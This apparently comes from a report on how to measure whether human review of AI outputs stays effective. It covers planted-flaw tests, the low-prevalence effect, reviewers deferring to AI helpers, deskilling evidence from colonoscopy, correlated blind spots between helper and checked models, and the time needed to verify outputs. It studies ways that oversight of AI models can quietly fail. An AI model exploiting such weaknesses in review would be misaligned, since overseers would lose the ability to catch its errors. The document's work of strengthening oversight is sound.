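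Testers who plant only one kind of flaw can underestimate how many errors escape. Suppose a body of work contains 30 natural errors of commission and 20 of omission, and reviewers find 90% of the first kind and 45% of the second. They find 27 and 9, or 36 in total, and miss 14. Testers who planted 20 flaws of commission and saw reviewers find 18 would estimate a total of 36 × 20 / 18 = 40 errors, and conclude that only 4 had escaped. If they had also planted 20 omissions, reviewers would have found about 9, and separate estimates for the two kinds would have given the correct total of 50. But this works only for kinds of error that somebody has listed. Zhang and colleagues regard their own test as necessary but not sufficient because it can miss kinds of error that are not on their list of flaws.

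Their work on real papers also shows that a system can respond differently to planted flaws than to real work. On the short fictional study, the system usually responded to missing evidence by giving no rating. On full-length economics papers it usually gave a high-risk rating instead, because a long paper nearly always contains some passage with the right vocabulary, which the system then judged inadequate. Two human annotators rated five of the papers, and the system was harsher than they were on 25 of the 33 points it rated. Someone relying on the planted omissions would have expected the system to say too little and would not have anticipated that it would judge real papers too harshly.

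### Errors that are too harsh or too generous

People may also treat two errors of the same size differently, depending on their direction and on who seems to have made them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8, which made the suggested mark too harsh, or 2, which made it too generous. The researchers attributed the suggested mark to either a human colleague or an AI grader, and the teachers then gave the mark they thought fair.

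When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the average gaps were about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

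That second result is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from a gap 0.63 points smaller under the AI label to one 0.41 points larger, so the effect could be as big as the one for harsh marks. A joint analysis of both groups gives better evidence that direction matters, because the AI label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous marks. The teachers' answers to later questions suggest that they took harshness as a sign of competence in an AI grader, but answers given after the decision can't establish what caused it.

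Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the uncorrected marks, because the teachers had a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were right. Goulas and colleagues chose this design to isolate deference to the source of the mark, and they note that real grading involves more ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue. The effect may therefore differ in size in ordinary work.

A planted flaw has to look as though it came from the same source as the real work. If reviewers believe a colleague wrote the flawed item, the test may miss any extra deference they show to an AI. Testers should also plant errors in both directions where the work allows it. For example, people who check an automated code reviewer's decisions should sometimes receive a faulty change it has approved and sometimes a sound change it has rejected. A test with only wrong approvals would not measure how readily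 people accept wrong rejections.

### Frequent planting makes reviewers look better

The number of planted flaws, like their content, can distort the result. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

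*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity did not change significantly on average. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not reliably differ from novices. The analysis probably overstates the shift, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished.

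A reviewer's sensitivity, d', can stay at 2 while her threshold, c, moves. With c at 0, she detects 84% of flawed items and wrongly flags 16% of sound ones. If errors become rare and c rises to 0.8, she detects 58% and wrongly flags about 4%. A test in which half the items are flawed might therefore give the first pair of rates when her daily work would give the second. Her d' on such a test probably predicts her daily work better than her detection rate does.

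A hospital study comes closer to real working conditions than the laboratory tasks. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal screening than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for a miss rate as high as 30%.

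Reading a mammogram is quite different from spending an hour on a code change, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the direction is likely to be the same for any reviewer who sees few errors, and a developer can trigger the effect without intending to. If 2% of outputs are naturally wrong and planted items make up a tenth of the queue, the flawed share rises to about 12%. Reviewers who notice this have good reason to flag more readily, and their detection rate will be higher during the test than it was before.

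A developer that planned to keep planting at that rate might welcome the change, as airports do with projected weapons. But the benefit may not extend to other kinds of errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a rare letter T among shapes resembling an L. They then scattered 50 extra trials, each containing a T, among the 250 ordinary ones. After the student answered an extra trial, the screen showed where the T was. With the extra trials, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and their false alarm rate did not rise noticeably.

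In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When the extra trials contained only one of the two letters, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, which used an eye tracker, students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often in the extra trials, but they did not examine more of the display.

If code reviewers respond similarly, regularly planting arithmetic bugs, for example, will make them better at finding arithmetic bugs but no better at finding security holes. The test score will rise faster than the detection rate for natural errors, so k will fall, and the fault-seeding estimate will understate how many errors remain. Results from students searching for letters are weak evidence about programmers, but a developer could check whether its reviewers respond this way by occasionally planting a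 kind of flaw it had never used before.

Feedback also affects the threshold for flagging. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards not flagging when people learned the result after every item, probably because they saw "nothing here" confirmed so often that they learned how rare targets were. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the extra trials. Their last experiment suggests that those trials helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not produce the benefit. A developer that wants to measure ordinary vigilance should therefore be careful about how much it tells reviewers while measuring it.

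### Reviewers may learn to recognise the test

A reviewer who has seen thirty planted flaws by the same author may notice that this author likes off-by-one errors or always chooses short changes. She can then find the flaws by recognising the author's habits. If she recognises a share q of the planted flaws this way and would have found a share d of the others by ordinary checking, the test will report

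measured detection rate = q + (1 − q) × d

With q at 30% and d at 40%, the result is 58%. Her score will also rise as she learns the habits, which a manager could mistake for improving oversight.

Zhang and colleagues accidentally planted flaws that software could detect from their wording alone. Their first method added a sentence that named the problem, and their simple keyword detector searched for the same phrases, so it caught every flaw. When they rewrote the flaws to read like natural descriptions of a faulty study, the detector caught 18%. This is an extreme case, since human reviewers are unlikely to depend so heavily on particular phrases. There seems to be little or no published evidence on how quickly people learn to recognise planted flaws at work, so a developer would have to measure this for itself.

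One way to test the resemblance is to show reviewers errors they have already caught, some planted and some natural, and ask which were planted. If they do no better than chance, the planted flaws have no obvious feature that gives them away. Asking about the whole queue would be less useful, because a reviewer could do well just by picking the items that contain errors. The natural errors in this test are all ones that somebody found, so planted flaws could match them perfectly and still be unlike the errors that everyone misses.

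### Making planted flaws more realistic

Testers can get better test items from errors that escaped review in the past. A bug that passed review and later caused a failure is realistic by definition, and testers can put it into a fresh piece of work. Unlike the natural errors that OpenAI used alongside inserted bugs in its CriticGPT study, which a reviewer had caught the first time, these errors are known to have passed review. But because each one got past at least one reviewer, they are probably harder to catch than the model's errors as a whole. If reviewers catch 40% of them, they probably miss less than 60% of all the model's errors. The collection also leaves out undiscovered errors, and it gradually goes out of date as new models make different mistakes.

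Current models can write flaws cheaply and in the same style as the rest of their output. Experts should still review the results, as they did for FindTheFlaws, because a model may introduce a "flaw" that turns out to be harmless. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write wrong but convincing solutions to school mathematics problems, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that similar methods could introduce subtle flaws. This would address the worry that planted errors are too crude. However, a model can only deliberately write errors that it can recognise, and it may be unable to recognise many of the errors it makes naturally.

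Testers can use the model's own errors instead of imitating them, by giving the current model tasks whose answers they can check and keeping its failures. But human judgement is least needed on such tasks, and reviewers' performance on them may be a poor guide to the rest of their work.

Planting flaws at a low rate limits the prevalence problem. If 2% of outputs are naturally wrong, replacing one item in 200 with a planted flaw raises the flawed share only to about 2.5%, which reviewers are unlikely to notice. This is slow, because the developer needs 8,000 reviewed items to accumulate 40 planted ones. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to insert 50 cancer cases into one hospital's screening. A developer that needs results sooner could estimate d' from a separate session with many flaws, as long as it did not report that session's detection rate as the rate for everyday work.

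Rotating the planted flaws makes the test harder to learn. Testers can retire each flaw after a few uses, change who writes them, and regularly introduce new kinds. But this makes results harder to compare over time, since a fall in the detection rate might only mean that the new flaws are harder to catch. To keep the average difficulty about the same, testers can write a large stock of flaws in advance and draw from it at random each month. They would still need to add new flaws when the model changes, and to report results for the old and new ones separately for a while.

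Finally, testers have to remove every planted flaw before anyone uses the work. QATestLab's *What Is Software Bug Seeding?* reports that testers often forget, and that removing a bug can create another. It recommends planting bugs only in separate branches, which are copies of the code kept apart from the release version, and checking twice that the bugs are gone. Ratings used for training need the same care, because if a rater prefers a planted wrong answer and her choice stays in the data, the developer will train its model towards that error.

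## What does the gap between assisted and unassisted raters reveal?

Reviewers who work with an AI helper can score well on a planted-flaw test even if their own judgment has declined. Testers can separate the person's contribution from the helper's by having some raters judge items with the helper and others judge the same items alone. A wider gap between the two groups' scores can mean that the helper has become more useful or that unassisted raters have become worse.

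### Three accuracies on the same items

The comparison requires separate accuracy scores for unassisted raters, assisted raters, and the helper alone. Testers get the helper's score by grading its own verdicts. All three scores should come from the same items, because otherwise one group might have had easier work. The table uses invented figures to show the main patterns.

| | Unassisted raters | Assisted raters | Helper alone |
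|---|---|---|---|
| Help adds to human judgment | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| The person adds nothing to the helper | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| The person makes the helper worse | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Hidden decline: at the start | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Hidden decline: a year later | 65% | 85% | 85% |

When help adds to human judgment, assisted raters are right more often than either the helper or unassisted raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this from Google DeepMind, where people checked the factual accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual raters judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers gave people these 280 sentences,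 along with the web evidence the AI had found, and let the AI decide the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time.

If a person and an AI together are no more accurate than the AI alone, an organisation could remove the person without losing accuracy on average. Contractors working with CriticGPT came close to this, catching about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, although they did filter out false complaints.

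A person working with an AI can also do worse than the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 74% on written cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In a hidden decline, the assisted score stays at 85% because raters increasingly accept whatever the helper concludes. A developer that scores only assisted raters would not notice the decline until the helper was unavailable or began making a kind of mistake that people used to catch.

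The gap between assisted and unassisted raters doubles in this example, from 10 points to 20. It would also double if a better helper raised assisted accuracy to 95% and unassisted accuracy stayed at 75%. Readers who see only the gap can't tell these cases apart, so testers should report all three scores each time.

A shrinking gap is just as ambiguous. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of raters, now more practiced, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The AI's evidence no longer helped significantly, and raters who saw its full reasoning, verdicts and confidence were less accurate than those working alone. The benefit had disappeared because the raters had improved. The researchers could see this because they ran a new unassisted group in each round.

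Practice also makes their 91.3% result harder to interpret. The comparable figure for unassisted raters, 89.3%, came from an earlier round, and in the last round unassisted raters combined with the AI reached 90.3%. The team's comparison of all groups in the same period shows more cleanly that the help worked. In that comparison, seeing the evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

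### The rescue rate

The accuracies of the unassisted rater, the helper and the assisted rater don't show whether the assisted rater is checking the helper's answers. Suppose the helper is right on 170 of 200 items, or 85%. An assisted rater who overturns 10 of the 170 right answers and corrects 10 of the 30 wrong ones also ends up with 170 right answers. She would have scored the same 85% by accepting everything.

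The rescue rate is the share of the helper's mistakes that the person corrects. Here it is 10 / 30, or 33%, whereas a rater who accepts everything has a rescue rate of zero. The overturn rate, the share of the helper's right answers that the person wrongly rejects, is 10 / 170, or about 6%. If the helper's accuracy is h, then

team accuracy = h × (1 − overturn rate) + (1 − h) × rescue rate

For yes-or-no verdicts, the rescue rate is a detection rate for the helper's mistakes, and the overturn rate is a false alarm rate. In this example, the two rates give a d' of about 1.1, so the rater has some ability to tell the helper's mistakes from its correct answers, even though the team score doesn't show it.

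The formula also shows that a team beats its helper only if the rescue rate divided by the overturn rate exceeds h / (1 − h). That ratio is about 5.7 for a helper that is right 85% of the time, and 49 for one that is right 98% of the time. With the same rescue and overturn rates, our rater and the better helper would together be right about 93% of the time, compared with 98% for the helper alone. So if a developer finds that teams have started doing worse than the helper alone, the reason may be that the helper has improved, not that the people have declined.

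Recent work suggests that assistance can lower the rescue rate while barely changing overall accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by a model and judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The human verdict was the most common answer among three raters. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. The table converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 items.

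| Right human verdicts per 1,000 items | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Where Sonnet is right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Where Sonnet is wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| All items | 625 | 617 |

People working alone were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw Sonnet's candidate answers, they were right on only 20.6%. In another form of help, Google's Gemini split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers. This raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A developer that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen a small improvement and missed this drop.

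Oversight depends on which mistakes raters make as well as how many. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the divided tasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters with help therefore raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the unsafe plans, as would be expected if help made them more reluctant to flag problems.

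Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not establish that help caused the differences. They also defined a model's mistakes by the answers it gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two of the datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the helpers could not. Still, raters' choices among the candidates fit the same pattern. On a deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had picked at random. This happened even though the candidates were in random order and raters could not see which one was Sonnet's top answer.

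*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the problem with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On 122 items where the model was unsure, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The raters were members of the public and many questions needed specialist knowledge, so experts might have corrected more of the model's errors.

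The effect of assistance seems to depend on what raters are shown. In the simultaneous comparison by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's evidence but not its reasoning or verdict were 79.3% accurate on sentences the AI judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. On sentences the AI misjudged, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on sentences the AI judged correctly, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted ones on sentences it misjudged. A developer that wants to preserve independent checking should probably show reviewers only the AI's evidence.

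### Do assisted raters check or defer?

Comparisons of this kind go back to a research design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model is better at a task than the raters but worse than experts. The raters try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without consulting the experts, whose answers are used for scoring. This lets researchers study how people oversee a model that knows more than they do, while still being able to check the results. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own answers, and Bowman and colleagues let people question a chatbot about difficult problems. People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone.

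In that result, the model's help appears to add to human judgment. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI conference paper by some of the researchers who made FindTheFlaws, examined the transcripts to see how people had achieved it. On factual questions, the 399 attempts with the model's help showed no sign that cross-examining it helped. People who ended with the right answer had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. People who asked the model nothing did best, and each further turn was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

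Some of the original success might come from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 47, and a model gets 60% right on both groups of questions. If she answers her 30 and copies the model on the other 70, she scores 30 + 42 = 72, beating the model's 60 without examining its reasoning. Once the model also gets her 30 questions right, this strategy gives exactly the model's score and corrects none of its errors.

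We can't tell from the transcripts whether people really did this. Harder questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if questioning the model was useful. On a second task, about long stories that people didn't have time to finish, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy. Recchia and colleagues think the strategy would not have worked there, because people couldn't have known the answers.

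The team then ran two experiments of its own. In the preliminary one, 192 online participants questioned GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice questions, and half of them also read arguments it had written for each choice. Neither group scored higher than the model alone, which scored 75%. Participants who only questioned it scored 69%, which was significantly worse, and those who also read the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

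In the main experiment, 106 paid freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer and learned that its answers were usually, but not always, correct. A randomly chosen half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking that answer. Everyone revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final estimate.

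GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. Participants with the suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other two preregistered measures, both based on how much probability people gave the correct answer, also showed no significant difference. The group with suggestions did significantly worse on all three measures in the first of two waves of participants, but not in the second.

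Participants could have scored 74% against the model's 75% in very different ways. They might have overturned 2% of the model's right answers and corrected 2% of its wrong ones, or overturned 15% and corrected 41%. The confidence ratings are more informative. Participants in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when that answer was wrong.

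The research helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But many participants treated a failure to find contradicting information as confirmation. The suggestions may have contributed, since experts who reviewed them for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before researching the questions. Without a comparison group that did the research without seeing the answer, we can't tell how much of the rise came from seeing it first.

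The researchers say their null results are weak evidence about more elaborate oversight methods, such as debates with several rounds. Their participants were not experts, the questions had only two possible answers, and both models are now old. They recommend that anyone testing a new method compare it with showing people the model's preferred answer. They knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten that baseline.

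Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most overseers of advanced models will increasingly be checking AI that is better than they are at the task.

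### Do people lose the skill they stop using?

Assisted raters who defer to the helper may also get less practice at judging for themselves. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence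 interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

If the true share of patients with adenomas stayed the same, these doctors became about a fifth less likely to find one. But the "adenoma detection rate" depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how well doctors look, and nobody knew how many had them. That makes it more like the number of errors a reviewer finds than the detection rate for planted flaws. Patients in the later period were somewhat younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower. Other differences between patients could still have affected the result, especially since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third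 of them.

Workload is another possible explanation, because busier doctors may look less carefully whether or not they have used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those done with AI (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The real increase was probably larger, since the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived.

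The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a real decline in detection, but it provides no evidence that doctors overlooked more of them.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Neither change from before to after was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between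 patients.

Both studies may be right. When researchers measured unassisted performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. They also counted only larger polyps, so their result could miss a decline in finding small ones. A reviewer who uses an AI critic every day is in a similar position to the Polish doctors, so a temporary effect would still be a problem.

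Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating. They added that if AI use does weaken unassisted performance, the unassisted groups in trials of AI may already have lost skill, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. The gap between assisted and unassisted groups could therefore partly reflect lost skill, even in trials that regulators and hospitals rely on.

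In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods with the AI switched off. This seems sensible whichever study is right, because the audit would show whether a particular hospital has the problem.

### When the helper shares the model's blind spots

A helper model can also make the same mistakes as the model it helps people check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that capable models tend to think alike, which makes them worse at overseeing each other. If both models get the same fact wrong, the helper will miss the error, and the reviewer may take that as independent confirmation that the output is correct.

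Shi and colleagues measured how often different judges were wrong on the same items, using a correlation that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical patterns of error. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model. If two judges each get a share p of items wrong and their errors have correlation φ, then

share of one judge's errors that the other also makes = p + φ × (1 − p)

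If p is 35%, roughly the models' error rate in that study, the overlap would be 35% for unrelated errors, about 62% for a correlation of 0.41, and about 74% for a correlation of 0.60. Gemini would therefore be wrong on about three-quarters of the items Sonnet got wrong, even though different companies built the two models.

Part of this overlap is probably due to the researchers deliberately selecting hard questions. Two models can also be wrong in different ways, and a critic may recognise a mistake in another model's answer that it would have made itself. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how many errors a critic would miss. They still suggest that choosing a helper from another developer is not enough to make its errors independent, and that people contribute something a second model doesn't.

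Shared blind spots do more damage if reviewers assume that the helper would have flagged any error. Suppose unassisted reviewers catch 40% of a model's errors. With a helper, they catch 90% of the errors it flags but, because of this assumption, only 20% of those it misses. If the helper misses 30% of the errors, reviewers catch 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. If it misses 74%, they catch about 38%, slightly less than the 40% they catch alone.

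Testers can plant flaws that the helper is known to miss, then compare the share that assisted and unassisted reviewers catch. A lower share among assisted reviewers would mean that they are discouraged from looking when the helper flags nothing. An ordinary planted-flaw test could easily miss this effect if the helper flags most of the planted flaws.

### Keeping an unassisted group

A developer can only make these comparisons if some reviewers still work without help. Software should randomly assign each item to assisted or unassisted review before anyone opens it. If reviewers chose for themselves, they would probably ask for help with the hard items, and the help would look worse than it is. The helper should also judge the unassisted items, with its verdicts hidden from the reviewer, so that testers can measure all three accuracies on comparable work. Testers can score the reviewers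 and the helper by using items with known answers, such as planted flaws.

Assigning whole days is simpler, and it worked in the Polish centres, where the equipment switched on or off automatically. But days differ in workload and the kind of work that arrives, so a developer would need many of them for a fair comparison. Randomly assigning each item avoids most of this problem, but a reviewer who has just used the helper may approach the next item differently.

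Alternating reviewers between assisted and unassisted work shows how well regular AI users work without it. To find out whether using AI has made them worse, the developer also needs a randomly chosen comparison group that works without AI for several months. If the alternating reviewers' unassisted scores fall while the comparison group's hold steady, regular AI use is the likely cause. If both groups' scores fall, the items have probably become harder, or something else has changed for everyone.

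The standing group will also gain practice that the others don't get, so it may score higher than they do even if nobody has lost skill. Testers can check for this by comparing each group with its own earlier scores on items of similar difficulty. When someone leaves the standing group, testers should choose a replacement at random from the same pool, since volunteers for unassisted work may be unusually confident or skilled.

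Unassisted reviewers need the same time, pay and instructions as everyone else, and access to the ordinary reference material. They also have to work without AI tools of their own. Recchia and colleagues told their participants not to use generative AI, but in an office it would be safer to block it during these reviews. If some reviewers use it anyway, testers should keep their results in the unassisted group and report the breach, because dropping those results could exclude the people who were struggling most.

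An easier alternative is to ask every reviewer for a verdict before showing her the helper's. This gives unassisted and assisted verdicts from the same person on the same item, and Shi and colleagues suggest it as a way to preserve independent judgment. But a reviewer who knows that help is coming may put little effort into her first verdict, so her unassisted score could fall even if her skill hasn't. It is therefore better to use this method alongside a random unassisted group than in place of one.

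Unassisted review may let more errors through, which is a problem if the output goes into a product. The developer can limit the problem by running the helper after the reviewer records her verdict and sending any disagreement to a second person before anyone uses the output. The first verdict should stay unchanged in the test data even if the second person overrules it.

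## What can the time needed to verify an output tell us?

Reviewers need time to check an output properly, even with an AI helper, and a model may produce work faster than they can read it. Time to verify is the time reviewers need to reach a verdict of a stated accuracy. It differs from the time they spend, which review software can log automatically. If a programmer approves a change after two minutes, the log records the two minutes but not whether they were enough.

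### Measuring the time needed

Testers measure the time needed by giving comparable reviewers items with known answers, such as a mix of planted flaws and vetted sound items, under randomly assigned time limits. They then plot accuracy against minutes and find the time at which the curve reaches the stated accuracy. Reviewers shouldn't choose their own times, because they would probably spend longest on the hardest items, and extra time would then seem to make them less accurate. Testers also need to report false alarms at each limit, since a hurried reviewer may reject whatever she hasn't finished reading.

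Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a simple curve from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. If an error is present and finding it takes κ minutes on average, then

share of errors found in t minutes = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

With κ at 7.8 minutes, for example, the curve gives these detection rates.

| Minutes per output | Errors found |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32% |
| 6 | 54% |
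| 12 | 78% |
| 18 | 90% |
| 36 | 99% |

If the developer's stated accuracy is a 90% detection rate, the time to verify is 18 minutes. Raising the target to 99% doubles it.

Few studies have measured how the share of AI errors people catch changes with the time they have to check, although one study of misleading models used limits of 3 and 10 minutes. Lijo tested an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short financial briefs containing one wrong figure. He limited how many lines of the companies' accounts it could look up, and nine lookups were enough to check everything. It corrected none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment used only 25 flawed briefs at each limit and didn't test people, but a developer could run the same design with its own reviewers and limit their time instead.

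### Why a fall in time spent is ambiguous

If the average review time drops from 18 minutes to 9, the work may have become easier, the reviewers may have better tools, or they may be taking less care. Better tools are plausible because 82% of the 2,590 respondents in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had used AI for code review. Less care is also plausible. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, AI-assisted contributions from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

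Lijo's model of a sensible reviewer shows how completely the logs can fail to separate good reasons from bad ones. The reviewer weighs minutes of checking against the later cost of an escaped error. If she believes that a share q of outputs are wrong, her best checking time is

t = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Here c is the minutes of later work an escaped error causes, R is the time it takes to repair an error she finds, and q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth her time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The table applies those values to three situations.

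| | True error rate | Rate she believes | Minutes of checking | Outputs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| The model improves | 1% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| Only her trust grows | 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% |

Her checking time falls by the same amount in both later cases, but she misses ten times as many errors when only her trust has grown. Lijo tested this by telling the AI reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true rate was 30%. Compared with when it was given the true rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none.

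The average was also misleading in that experiment. The misinformed reviewer averaged about two lookups per brief but made none in 29 of 40 cases. An average of 6 minutes per code change could likewise mean that reviewers spent 18 minutes reading each of a third of the changes and approved the rest as soon as they opened them. A developer should therefore look at the full distribution of review times.

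Planted flaws help explain why reviewers are spending less time. If reviewers take half as long but catch the same share of comparable flaws, the likely reason is easier work or better tools. If they catch fewer, they are probably taking less care. To cover natural errors too, a second reviewer can recheck a random sample of approved outputs, with ample time and without knowing the first verdict. To separate better tools from easier work, testers can time reviewers on outputs they haven't seen, stored from before the change. If reviewers also check these faster with the same accuracy, better tools explain the fall.

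### When output outgrows reviewing time

Twelve reviewers with six hours a day for reviewing have 12 × 6 × 60 = 4,320 minutes. That is enough for 240 outputs at 18 minutes each. If output rises to 720 a day, each gets 6 minutes, or two thirds go unread. A single ratio expresses the problem:

minutes needed / minutes available = (outputs × time to verify) / reviewer minutes

The ratio was 1 at the start and is now 720 × 18 / 4,320 = 3. A value above 1 means that reviewers can't give every output the time that the stated accuracy requires, however skilled and diligent they are. At 3, they can fully check at most one output in three. A value of 1 or less means that reviewers have enough time, but not that they use it.

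How many errors go uncaught depends on both the ratio and how reviewers divide their time. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong and the earlier curve applies.

| | Wrong outputs | Found | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 outputs, 18 minutes each | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 720 outputs, 6 minutes each | 36 | 19 | 17 |
| 720 outputs, a third read for 18 minutes | 36 | 11 | 25 |

Spreading the time thinly looks better here because reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes of reading. But a programmer may need five minutes to understand a change before she can find anything wrong with it. If an 18-minute review still finds 90% of errors, a 6-minute review finds only about 16%, or 6 of the 36, and it is better to spend 18 minutes on each of a third of the changes. A developer therefore needs to measure how the share of errors its own reviewers find rises with review time before deciding how to divide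 that time.

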